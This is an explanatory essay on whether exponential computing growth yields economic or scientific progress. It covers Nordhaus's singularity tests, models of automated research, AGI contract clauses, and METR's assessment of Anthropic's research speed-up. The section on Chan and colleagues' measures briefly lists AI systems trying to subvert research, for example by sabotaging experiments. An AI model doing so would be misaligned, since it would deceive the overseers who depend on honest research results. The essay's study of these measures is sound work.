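The fall might have been steeper without computers, so it does not show that they are useless for finding drugs. But faster computers do little about the causes that Scannell and his colleagues proposed. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies got used to spending heavily on research, and they put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein.

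Scannell and Jim Bosley explained the trouble with brute-force screening in a 2016 paper, "When Quality Beats Quantity". A laboratory test is useful only if its results match what happens in patients. They calculated that raising the correlation between the two by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten, or sometimes a hundred, times as many molecules. Computers mostly increase the number of candidate molecules, while the correlation depends on how well researchers understand the disease.

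The decline in drug approvals per dollar stopped in about 2010. In "Breaking Eroom's Law" (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that approvals per dollar had since risen somewhat. They attributed much of the rise to better information about which molecules to pursue, including evidence from human genetics, which nobody could have gathered without cheap sequencing and computing. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases, where trials are smaller. So computing probably did help, but it had grown exponentially throughout the decline too, so nobody could have told from its growth alone whether approvals per dollar were rising or falling.

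### What ten times the computing buys

Faster computing is much more closely linked to progress in some other fields. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of computing power and performance in five of them and estimated how much each tenfold increase in computing power had improved performance.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain for ten times the computing |
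|---|---|---|
| Weather | Accuracy of temperature forecasts three days ahead | A third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | Match between predicted and real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |

In each field the relationship is roughly

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

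so exponential growth in computing produces only steady, linear improvement. Economists usually assume something more generous, that a given percentage increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage.

CRA's *How Big Trends in Computing Are Shaping Science* (2024) quotes Thompson as saying that the computing used for weather forecasts grew about a trillion-fold between 1955 and 2019. That is twelve tenfold increases, and if each made forecasts a third of a degree more accurate, the total improvement was about four degrees. Farmers and airlines benefit from this improvement, and one estimate values weather forecasts at $31.5 billion a year to the American economy. But the improvement is much smaller than the trillion-fold rise alone would suggest.

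The oil figures are less impressive than they look because companies drill the easiest wells first. With the same amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. To keep the rate level, BP had to multiply its computing by 10^(14/43), or about 2.1, every year, so doubling it annually would not quite have been enough.

Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance, depending on the field. For chess it explains 88 per cent, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms. The chess figure probably overstates the contribution of computing power, because programs and hardware improved together and a statistical fit can attribute gains from better programs to hardware. Thompson and colleagues also cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer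 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more computing power.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, raised its typical score on the hardest proteins from a little under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. If each tenfold increase in computing added 6.7 points, that gain would have taken about ten thousand times as much computing, but DeepMind achieved it largely by redesigning the program. Predicting a protein's structure does not by itself produce a medicine, and six years later regulators had still approved no AI-designed drug.

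### More researchers for the same progress

A wider study covers research in general. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker gives an estimate of the number of researchers. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers will keep living standards rising at a steady percentage rate.

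American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but research productivity across the economy has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. As a result, growth is now a little over half as fast as it was in the 1930s. Research productivity for new drugs has fallen by about 3.5 per cent a year.

The figure for drugs is a smaller decline than Eroom's law implies, which is about 7.4 per cent a year. Bloom and his colleagues adjusted spending for researchers' wages, which rose faster than ordinary prices. Their data run to 2015 and so include part of the recovery.

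The fall in research productivity depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders adds one bushel to an acre's yield every year. The team is doing as well as ever, but one bushel is a smaller percentage of a larger harvest, so its research productivity falls by definition. Percentages make sense for living standards but are less suitable for a list of goals in which each cure counts once. For those goals, the record of drugs developed per dollar is better evidence.

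Researchers had better computers in every decade of this record, yet sustaining growth took more and more researchers. On the evidence up to the 2010s, growth in computing power was a poor predictor of progress towards human goals.

### When computing can replace everything else

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks when fast progress in computing would speed up the whole economy. Such progress need not do so, because people also want things that are not information. Nordhaus gives the example of food, which phones cannot provide, however much people love them.

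The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of computers to workers when computers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers. Firms find it hard to switch from workers to computers if σ is 0.5, but easy if it is 2.

Let K be the amount of information capital, meaning computers and software, A its quality and L the amount of labour. With equal weights on the two inputs, a standard formula for output is

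Y = [½(AK)^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of AK × L. The table fixes labour at 1 and shows output as AK grows.

| Information capital, AK | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computers and labour, is 0.5, a million times as much computing cannot double output more than once, because labour becomes the bottleneck. The share of income that goes to computers shrinks towards zero, since they are nearly free and adding more of them raises output by almost nothing. If σ is 2, computers gradually take over the work, and output eventually grows in proportion to computing.

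Above 1, a feedback loop also starts. Some of the output goes into building more computers, which produce more output. If quality A improves at a constant rate h, and people invest a share s of output, then the growth rate of output eventually approaches

h + s × c × e^(ht)

where c is a constant. The growth rate therefore grows exponentially, although innovation never speeds up. Output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's second model for computing, and so it never reaches infinity on any date. Nordhaus has to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did, and he puts the singularity at the point where the economy grows by 20 per cent a year.

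In one simulation, he holds labour constant, lets technology improve capital by 10 per cent a year and sets σ at 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, but total income grows so fast that wages also soar, rising by 200 per cent a year in year 80.

Consumers can also speed up growth if they spend a rising share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American spending going back to 1929 and found a slight tendency for spending to shift away from those goods. Households, for example, did not spend a growing share of their income on light as it became almost free.

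### The six tests

Nordhaus then compared the model's predictions with American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| What the model predicts before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
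| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, though computers themselves had recently lost ground | Positive |
| Official figures hide fast progress, which shows up in industries that use computers | Those industries did not speed up across the board | Negative |

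Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined. The two positive results are weak. In Nordhaus's model, growth becomes visibly explosive once capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at the rate since 2000, it would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

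The economist Robin Hanson draws a different conclusion in *Failed Singularity Model*, that the evidence counts against the model. Four of the six predictions failed in the draft he read, and he adds that the best estimates of the elasticity are below 1. He praises the model for making predictions that can fail, but notes that it is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity and asks whether anyone has a simple model that fits the data better.

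Hanson is right that the tests are limited. They test for a singularity in which computers gradually replace labour, and a different kind might give none of these signs in advance. A commenter on the forum post *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly objects that Nordhaus uses only a little short-term data and a very opinionated model.

His dates are also fragile, because he extends capital's share in a straight line while his model makes it curve. In the model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows in proportion to (AK/L)^ρ. For capital's share to go from 40 to 80 per cent, that ratio must rise sixfold, so AK/L must rise by a factor of 6^(1/ρ). Suppose AK/L grows by 13 per cent a year, 10 per cent from better technology and the rest from investment.

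| Elasticity, σ | Necessary rise in AK/L | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 360 million-fold | 161 |
| 1.25 | 7,776-fold | 73 |
| 1.5 | 216-fold | 44 |
| 2 | 36-fold | 29 |

The row for 1.25 agrees well with Nordhaus's simulation. But we cannot tell from the evidence whether the elasticity is 1.1, 1.25 or slightly below 1. If it is below 1, the singularity never comes. AI could also change the elasticity by letting computers do work that only people could do when Nordhaus collected his data.

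### The tests in 2026

Three of the tests have newer evidence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that American workers produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of the range over the past two years. It was higher than in the 2010s but close to the average since the 1940s, so this test remains negative. The measure differs a little from Nordhaus's in a way that should favour a singularity, since output per hour rises when firms simply buy workers more equipment.

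Investment has changed much more. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) lists plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend a combined total of up to $740 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The new total equals a little over 2 per cent of American GDP, although some of the money goes abroad. This supports the prediction that information capital will become a larger part of all capital. However, the spending reflects what companies expect from AI, and they will own the data centres whether or not those expectations come true.

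Labour's share of income has fallen. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 was likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Under Nordhaus's scheme, this is a sign of an approaching singularity, but the fall could have other causes. The figure counts income before depreciation, and AI chips wear out or go out of date quickly. Companies need a larger share of income to replace them, which can push labour's share down even if computers are not replacing any workers.

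The pace at which labour's share falls matters more than the direction. If it kept falling by half a point a year from 49.6 per cent, it would take about 60 years to reach 20 per cent. A take-off should look quite different. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The share starts higher because the paper measures it differently. It falls by nearly four points a year, which would be obvious without a statistical test. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. The figures for 2026 are compatible with the early stages of either scenario.

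### If AI does the research

All the evidence so far comes from a time when people did the research and computers helped. If AI systems did the research themselves, the number of researchers could grow as fast as the number of chips, and the need for ever more researchers might no longer be an obstacle.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out this case in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). In a simplified version, A is the level of technology, R the number of researchers, and

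dA/dt = R × A^φ

When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces a falling percentage rate of progress, as Bloom and his colleagues found. Growth then settles at a rate determined by how fast the number of researchers increases, and the supply of people limits that increase.

Now let machines, K, do all the research, and let better technology speed up the building of machines:

dA/dt = K × A^φ and dK/dt = s × A × K

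Each advance makes the machines multiply faster, and the added machines produce further advances. Dividing one equation by the other shows that A eventually grows in proportion to K^(1/(2−φ)), so dK/dt is proportional to K raised to a power above 1. Both A and K therefore become infinite in a finite time. This happens for every φ below 1, however hard new ideas become to find. As with the other curves of this kind, they would stay finite if each round of improvement took some minimum time, though growth could still become extremely fast.

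The result holds only if machines do all the research. Aghion and his co-authors also consider tasks that people must still do and that nothing else can replace. These tasks eventually hold growth back, no matter how well machines do the rest. Jones now calls them "weak links". *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his latest paper on the subject, includes his comparison with a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

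A research project shows how weak links work. Suppose it takes 100 weeks, and AI learns to do some of the tasks instantly.

| Weeks of work that AI takes over | Weeks left | Speed of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1× |
| 50 | 50 | 2× |
| 80 | 20 | 5× |
| 95 | 5 | 20× |
| 99 | 1 | 100× |

Automating the first 80 weeks of a 100-week project makes it five times as fast, and automating the next 19 speeds it up by another factor of twenty. Because most of the gain comes at the end, someone who measured progress halfway through could easily conclude that AI had little effect. This is the best reason not to rely on the weak results of 2026.

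Jones expects weak links to delay the effects of AI, perhaps by decades, but not to prevent them. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Drawing on *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), written with Christopher Tonetti, he suggests that growth could pass 5 per cent if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reach a similar figure for the next 10 to 15 years. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely and 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. They think an explosion in what AI can do has already begun, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can turn it into explosive growth, but only if AI quickly automates the whole economy, AI also automates research, people keep spending on what AI produces, firms invest, and cyberattacks don't destroy the gains. At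 4.7 per cent growth, people would be twice as rich in 15 years. That would be remarkable, but the growth rate would still be well below Nordhaus's threshold.

### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, looked for the parts of scientific work that limit overall progress. The team analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

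Nearly half of the researchers used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Yet about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Ideas and analysis had become quicker, and experiments and checking had become the bottleneck. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, says discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

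Saving seven hours a week is a real gain, but a small one compared with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured. Someone who works 45 hours a week could do the same work in 38, or about 18 per cent more research in the same time. If research productivity halves every 13 years, that gain makes up for about three years of decline. AI would have to save more time every year to reverse the trend.

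The backlog can grow even when scientists are testing more ideas. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses and laboratories test 20 per cent more of them, the backlog grows although science has sped up. It may also contain better ideas than before, letting researchers choose which ones deserve an experiment. The hours are also the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

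Many scientists are more hopeful than these results suggest. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), an OpenAI study, 98 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the study drew on scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and they probably already thought well of AI. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and neither is what holds up progress in medicine.

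The bottleneck also explains why mathematics has moved much faster than medicine. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a mathematical result at almost no cost, often as soon as another program produces it. AI can therefore try a huge number of candidates and learn from every failure. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. In November 2026, volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, whereas the trial of rentosertib, a lung drug designed with AI, will take about three years.

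AI could help medicine without making trials any faster. Only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases, so a system that predicted failures well could save most of the effort that companies now waste. Building one would mean improving the correlation Scannell and Bosley wrote about, between preclinical results and outcomes in patients. Data from patients would probably help with that more than additional chips.

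### Quiggin's knife-edge

In October 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under a new title, *The Singularity has been postponed*. He had been reading a debate about AI and growth, and realised that he had already sketched the relevant analysis in the review.

Quiggin's review begins by describing how Kurzweil's publisher posted him the book from America. It took six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's day, while anyone with an Internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Information had become almost free, but other goods still moved at the old pace, and Quiggin thought that people who worked with computers all day were likely to miss this.

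His main argument, set out in the original *Singularity draft review* (2005), concerns the price elasticity of demand for computing. This is the percentage by which people increase their use of computing when its price falls by 1 per cent. If it is ε, then total spending on computing is proportional to

price^(1 − ε)

If the price of computing halves every two years, it falls about a thousand-fold in twenty years. Spending on computing would then fall to a quarter of its original level if the price elasticity of demand were 0.8, or quadruple if it were 1.2. Spending would stay the same only if the elasticity were exactly 1, which Quiggin calls a "knife-edge".

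Faster computing might only let computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy continues at its own slow pace. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, speeding up each one. Quiggin's example of the second possibility is communications, where productivity growth had been 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then jumped to 70 per cent in about 1990 for anything engineers could digitise. He wrote that a few years of such growth across the economy would not quite be Kurzweil's singularity, but would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

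He also suggested that the elasticity might stay close to 1 because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where each further improvement takes exponentially more computing. Thompson and his colleagues later found this pattern in all five fields they studied. It helps explain how people can keep buying vastly more computing without spending a much larger share of their income on it, and without their lives changing nearly as fast.

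The title of the October post overstates its argument, which does not postpone anything to a particular date. In 2005 Quiggin declined to rule out very rapid growth, and his introduction to another reprint, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), also leaves the possibility open. He writes that AI will take over the economy if superintelligent agents are developed. Otherwise, he expects it to transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely as they were, and he expects most of the money now going into data centres to be lost. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but says nobody can be sure.

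In that second outcome, the singularity could occur under one definition but not the other, because computing power could pass any level a forecaster chose while patients with Alzheimer's disease still waited for the same clinical trials as before.

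## Thresholds written into contracts, forecasts and company policies

A vague definition matters more once a payment or a safety rule depends on it, because someone then has to decide whether it applies, and others may have reasons to dispute the answer. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work.

### The AGI clause

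When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" can be measured in different ways. If AI does better than people in 70 per cent of occupations, and those occupations earn 40 per cent of all wages, it meets the definition when work is counted by occupation but not when it is counted by wages. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, although OpenAI stood to gain from that decision because Microsoft's rights would not cover the new system.

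*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's later wording. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

The profit threshold made sense as protection for investors, but profit is a poor proxy for intelligence. Apple has made about $100 billion in a single year, mostly from phones. A brilliant AI system might never make that much if competition from equally good systems kept prices low. Applying the threshold also required judgement, because the systems only had to be able to generate the profit, and people can disagree about a forecast.

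In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. It did not say in the announcement who the experts would be or what test they would apply. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that mostly replaced the panel's verdict with dates.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
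| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, without exclusive rights |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

The April announcement describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the April terms already included the main change, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access. As of late 2026, no payment between the companies seems to depend on whether anyone has built AGI.

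The October agreement had also contained a threshold based on computing. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing limits, set far above what developers then used for training. The companies relied on experts to recognise AGI, but they based the limit that engineers would have to follow from day to day on computing, which engineers could measure.

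### Every task and every job

Forecasters have a similar problem with definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, January 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, so they used the capability reading.

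The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of things computers can nearly do already, while "every occupation" makes them picture a surgeon or a plumber. The difference in wording changed the forecast more than a year of AI news did. In a similar survey in 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, the date for every task was 2060, so it moved by only 13 years between the surveys.

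The same problem applies to a newer and larger collection of forecasts. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites a 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions, which found roughly a 50 per cent probability of human-level AGI within a few decades. If the forecasters had different events in mind, as Grace's respondents seem to have had, their average date does not refer to any single event.

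Forecasters can define progress more precisely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used "effective compute", which is how many times as much computing the developers of an older model would have needed to match a newer one using the older methods. If the newer model used twice as much computing, and its methods needed half as much for the same result, effective compute rose fourfold. This still measures growth in computing, but it counts better programs as well as more chips.

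### How prediction platforms word it

On prediction platforms, people forecast events and someone later announces the answer, so each question needs conditions that a stranger can check. The best-known question about advanced AI on the platform Metaculus does not mention a singularity. It asks when someone will announce a single AI system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a person
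- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot parts
- average 90 per cent on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75 per cent in every subject
- solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

These conditions are exact, but the date depends on when the hardest one is met. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and run a hospital would not count if it failed to assemble the Ferrari. A system could also meet all four conditions and change little, because none of them measures effects on people's lives.

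On the platform Manifold, the user who writes a question normally also announces the answer. The answer to a question there about whether "the singularity" will occur by some year can therefore depend on one user's opinion.

Betting prices will also tend to understate the chance of the kind of singularity Good and Vinge feared, however carefully someone words the question. If AI kills everyone, nobody collects the winnings, so a person who thinks this likely has no financial reason to bet on it.

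### How fast the world economy doubles

Some economists and AI researchers define the turning point by how long the world economy takes to double. In "Economics of the Singularity" (2008), Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a sudden, very large jump in growth. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. The shift to farming multiplied the growth rate by about 280, and the shift to industry by about 60. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

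In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Metaculus turned this definition into a forecasting question.

If output grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Growth of 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent world rate, doubles output in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes annual growth of 19 per cent, close to Nordhaus's threshold of 20 per cent, and doubling it in one year takes 100 per cent.

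This definition uses figures that statisticians already publish, and output is closer to human goals than calculations per second are, because it reflects what people buy, make and build. But the definition can still mislead. If a war halved world output and the survivors rebuilt everything in four years, output would double without anyone being richer than before the war. The warehouse of idle processors would also count towards output, because national accounts treat newly built machines as investment whether or not anyone switches them on.

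Economic output can also fail to reflect an achievement. A free cure for Alzheimer's disease would add little to output and might even lower it at first, because families would stop paying for nursing homes. As with the price of light, official figures could leave out much of what people had gained.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims that AGI is near, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage settled on a list of ten tasks as part of a bet. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges. AI would have to:

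- follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who is not an expert
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
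- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

This is close to the formula for the achieved-goals definition, with ten equal weights, θ = 80 per cent and a deadline in place of T. But the list describes what machines can do, which may not match what people want. For example, having more screenplays is not an important goal for most people.

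In 2026 Live Science reported that Marcus considers the idea of AI having passed AGI "laughable", but it didn't say how many of the tasks AI can do. The judges have until the deadline. AI very probably meets the last item, since Claude wrote its proof of the Riemann hypothesis in such a form. The discovery must involve little or no human help, so a judge who thinks that proof is also worthy of a Nobel prize would have to decide whether Alpöge's part in it was small enough.

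The legal briefs raise the same problem as relapses in a small trial. A system that invents a case in one of every hundred briefs on average might still write 300 without inventing any. The prizes depend on taste, and human juries often disagree about them. A strict judge and a generous one could easily differ by three or four tasks, enough to decide the bet.

### Twice as fast as before

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that amounts to a test for the early stages of an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. The company must observe or expect its AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate anyone sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from extra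 computing or other resources.

The words "or expect" matter a lot. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

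In a prospectus for investors on 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it might soon meet the threshold but had not judged any current model to exceed it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. In the technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it thought, though it was uncertain, that this model did not meet the threshold either. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had written on 9 November that anyone surprised by the speed-up should have expected it.

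Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two documents can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the research. Letting expectations count is sensible in a safety policy, because a warning is more useful before the danger than after it. It would be a bad rule for a contract, since one side could trigger a payment just by making a forecast. It would also be a bad way to date the singularity, because the date would record when a company changed its expectations.

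### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure such a speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

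The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Most of the figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The figure of 1.7 comes from Mowshowitz, and the figure of 12 from Brinsa.

| What the estimate uses | Speed-up |
|---|---|
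| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
| The same models, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff's opinion of their own productivity | 12 |

These estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so some fall below a threshold of two and others above it. The range comes largely from different assumptions about how difficulty is spread among the tasks, because an index of ability has no natural unit. As with chess ratings, progress can be steady on one scale and speed up on another, even if both scales rank the models in the same order.

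The measured speedup also depends on the period used for comparison. If a company gained 10 points in a slow year and 15 in a fast one, a gain of 20 points this year is twice the slow rate but only a third faster than the fast one. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared recent progress with one period of about a year and a half. Brinsa notes that a slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was.

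The staff's figure of 12 measures something other than overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, shows how it could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Progress in effective compute comes from more computing power and better methods, whose growth rates add. If each supplied half of the old progress and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Discovering better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power stays fixed, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times as much labour, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries run out.

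The calculation depends on those assumptions, and the staff answered an informal poll by clicking on emojis. People also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a demanding definition of "4x", under which a company would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) separated how much faster people finish tasks from how much more valuable their work is. For example, someone who uses AI to make twenty charts that nobody needed works much faster but adds very little value.

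Experiments can err in the other direction. METR (2026) found in February that its trial with software developers was probably underestimating the benefit of AI, because the trial was missing the tasks that developers expected AI to help with most.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which estimate is best and have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

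### Fourteen measures instead of one

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track fourteen measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. They include:

- how AI alone, people alone and the two together perform on the same research tasks
- how much less computing it takes each year to reach a given level of performance
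- how researchers spend their time
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging experiments
- what share of research spending goes on computing
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

The share of a company's spending that goes to computing resembles Nordhaus's test of capital's share of income, but for a single company. Like his test, it can mislead on its own, since it also rises when chips get more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the measures together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also contained more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

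They also list each measure's weaknesses. Tests can become useless when models reach the top score, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Test questions can leak into training data. Companies can publish only their good results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

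Fourteen measures describe the situation better than one, but they do not give a yes-or-no answer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues set no level at which automation becomes excessive. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar figures, but neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Anyone setting a threshold would have to weigh the measures against each other, as with a list of human goals.

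### When people aim at the measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put Goodhart's law in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

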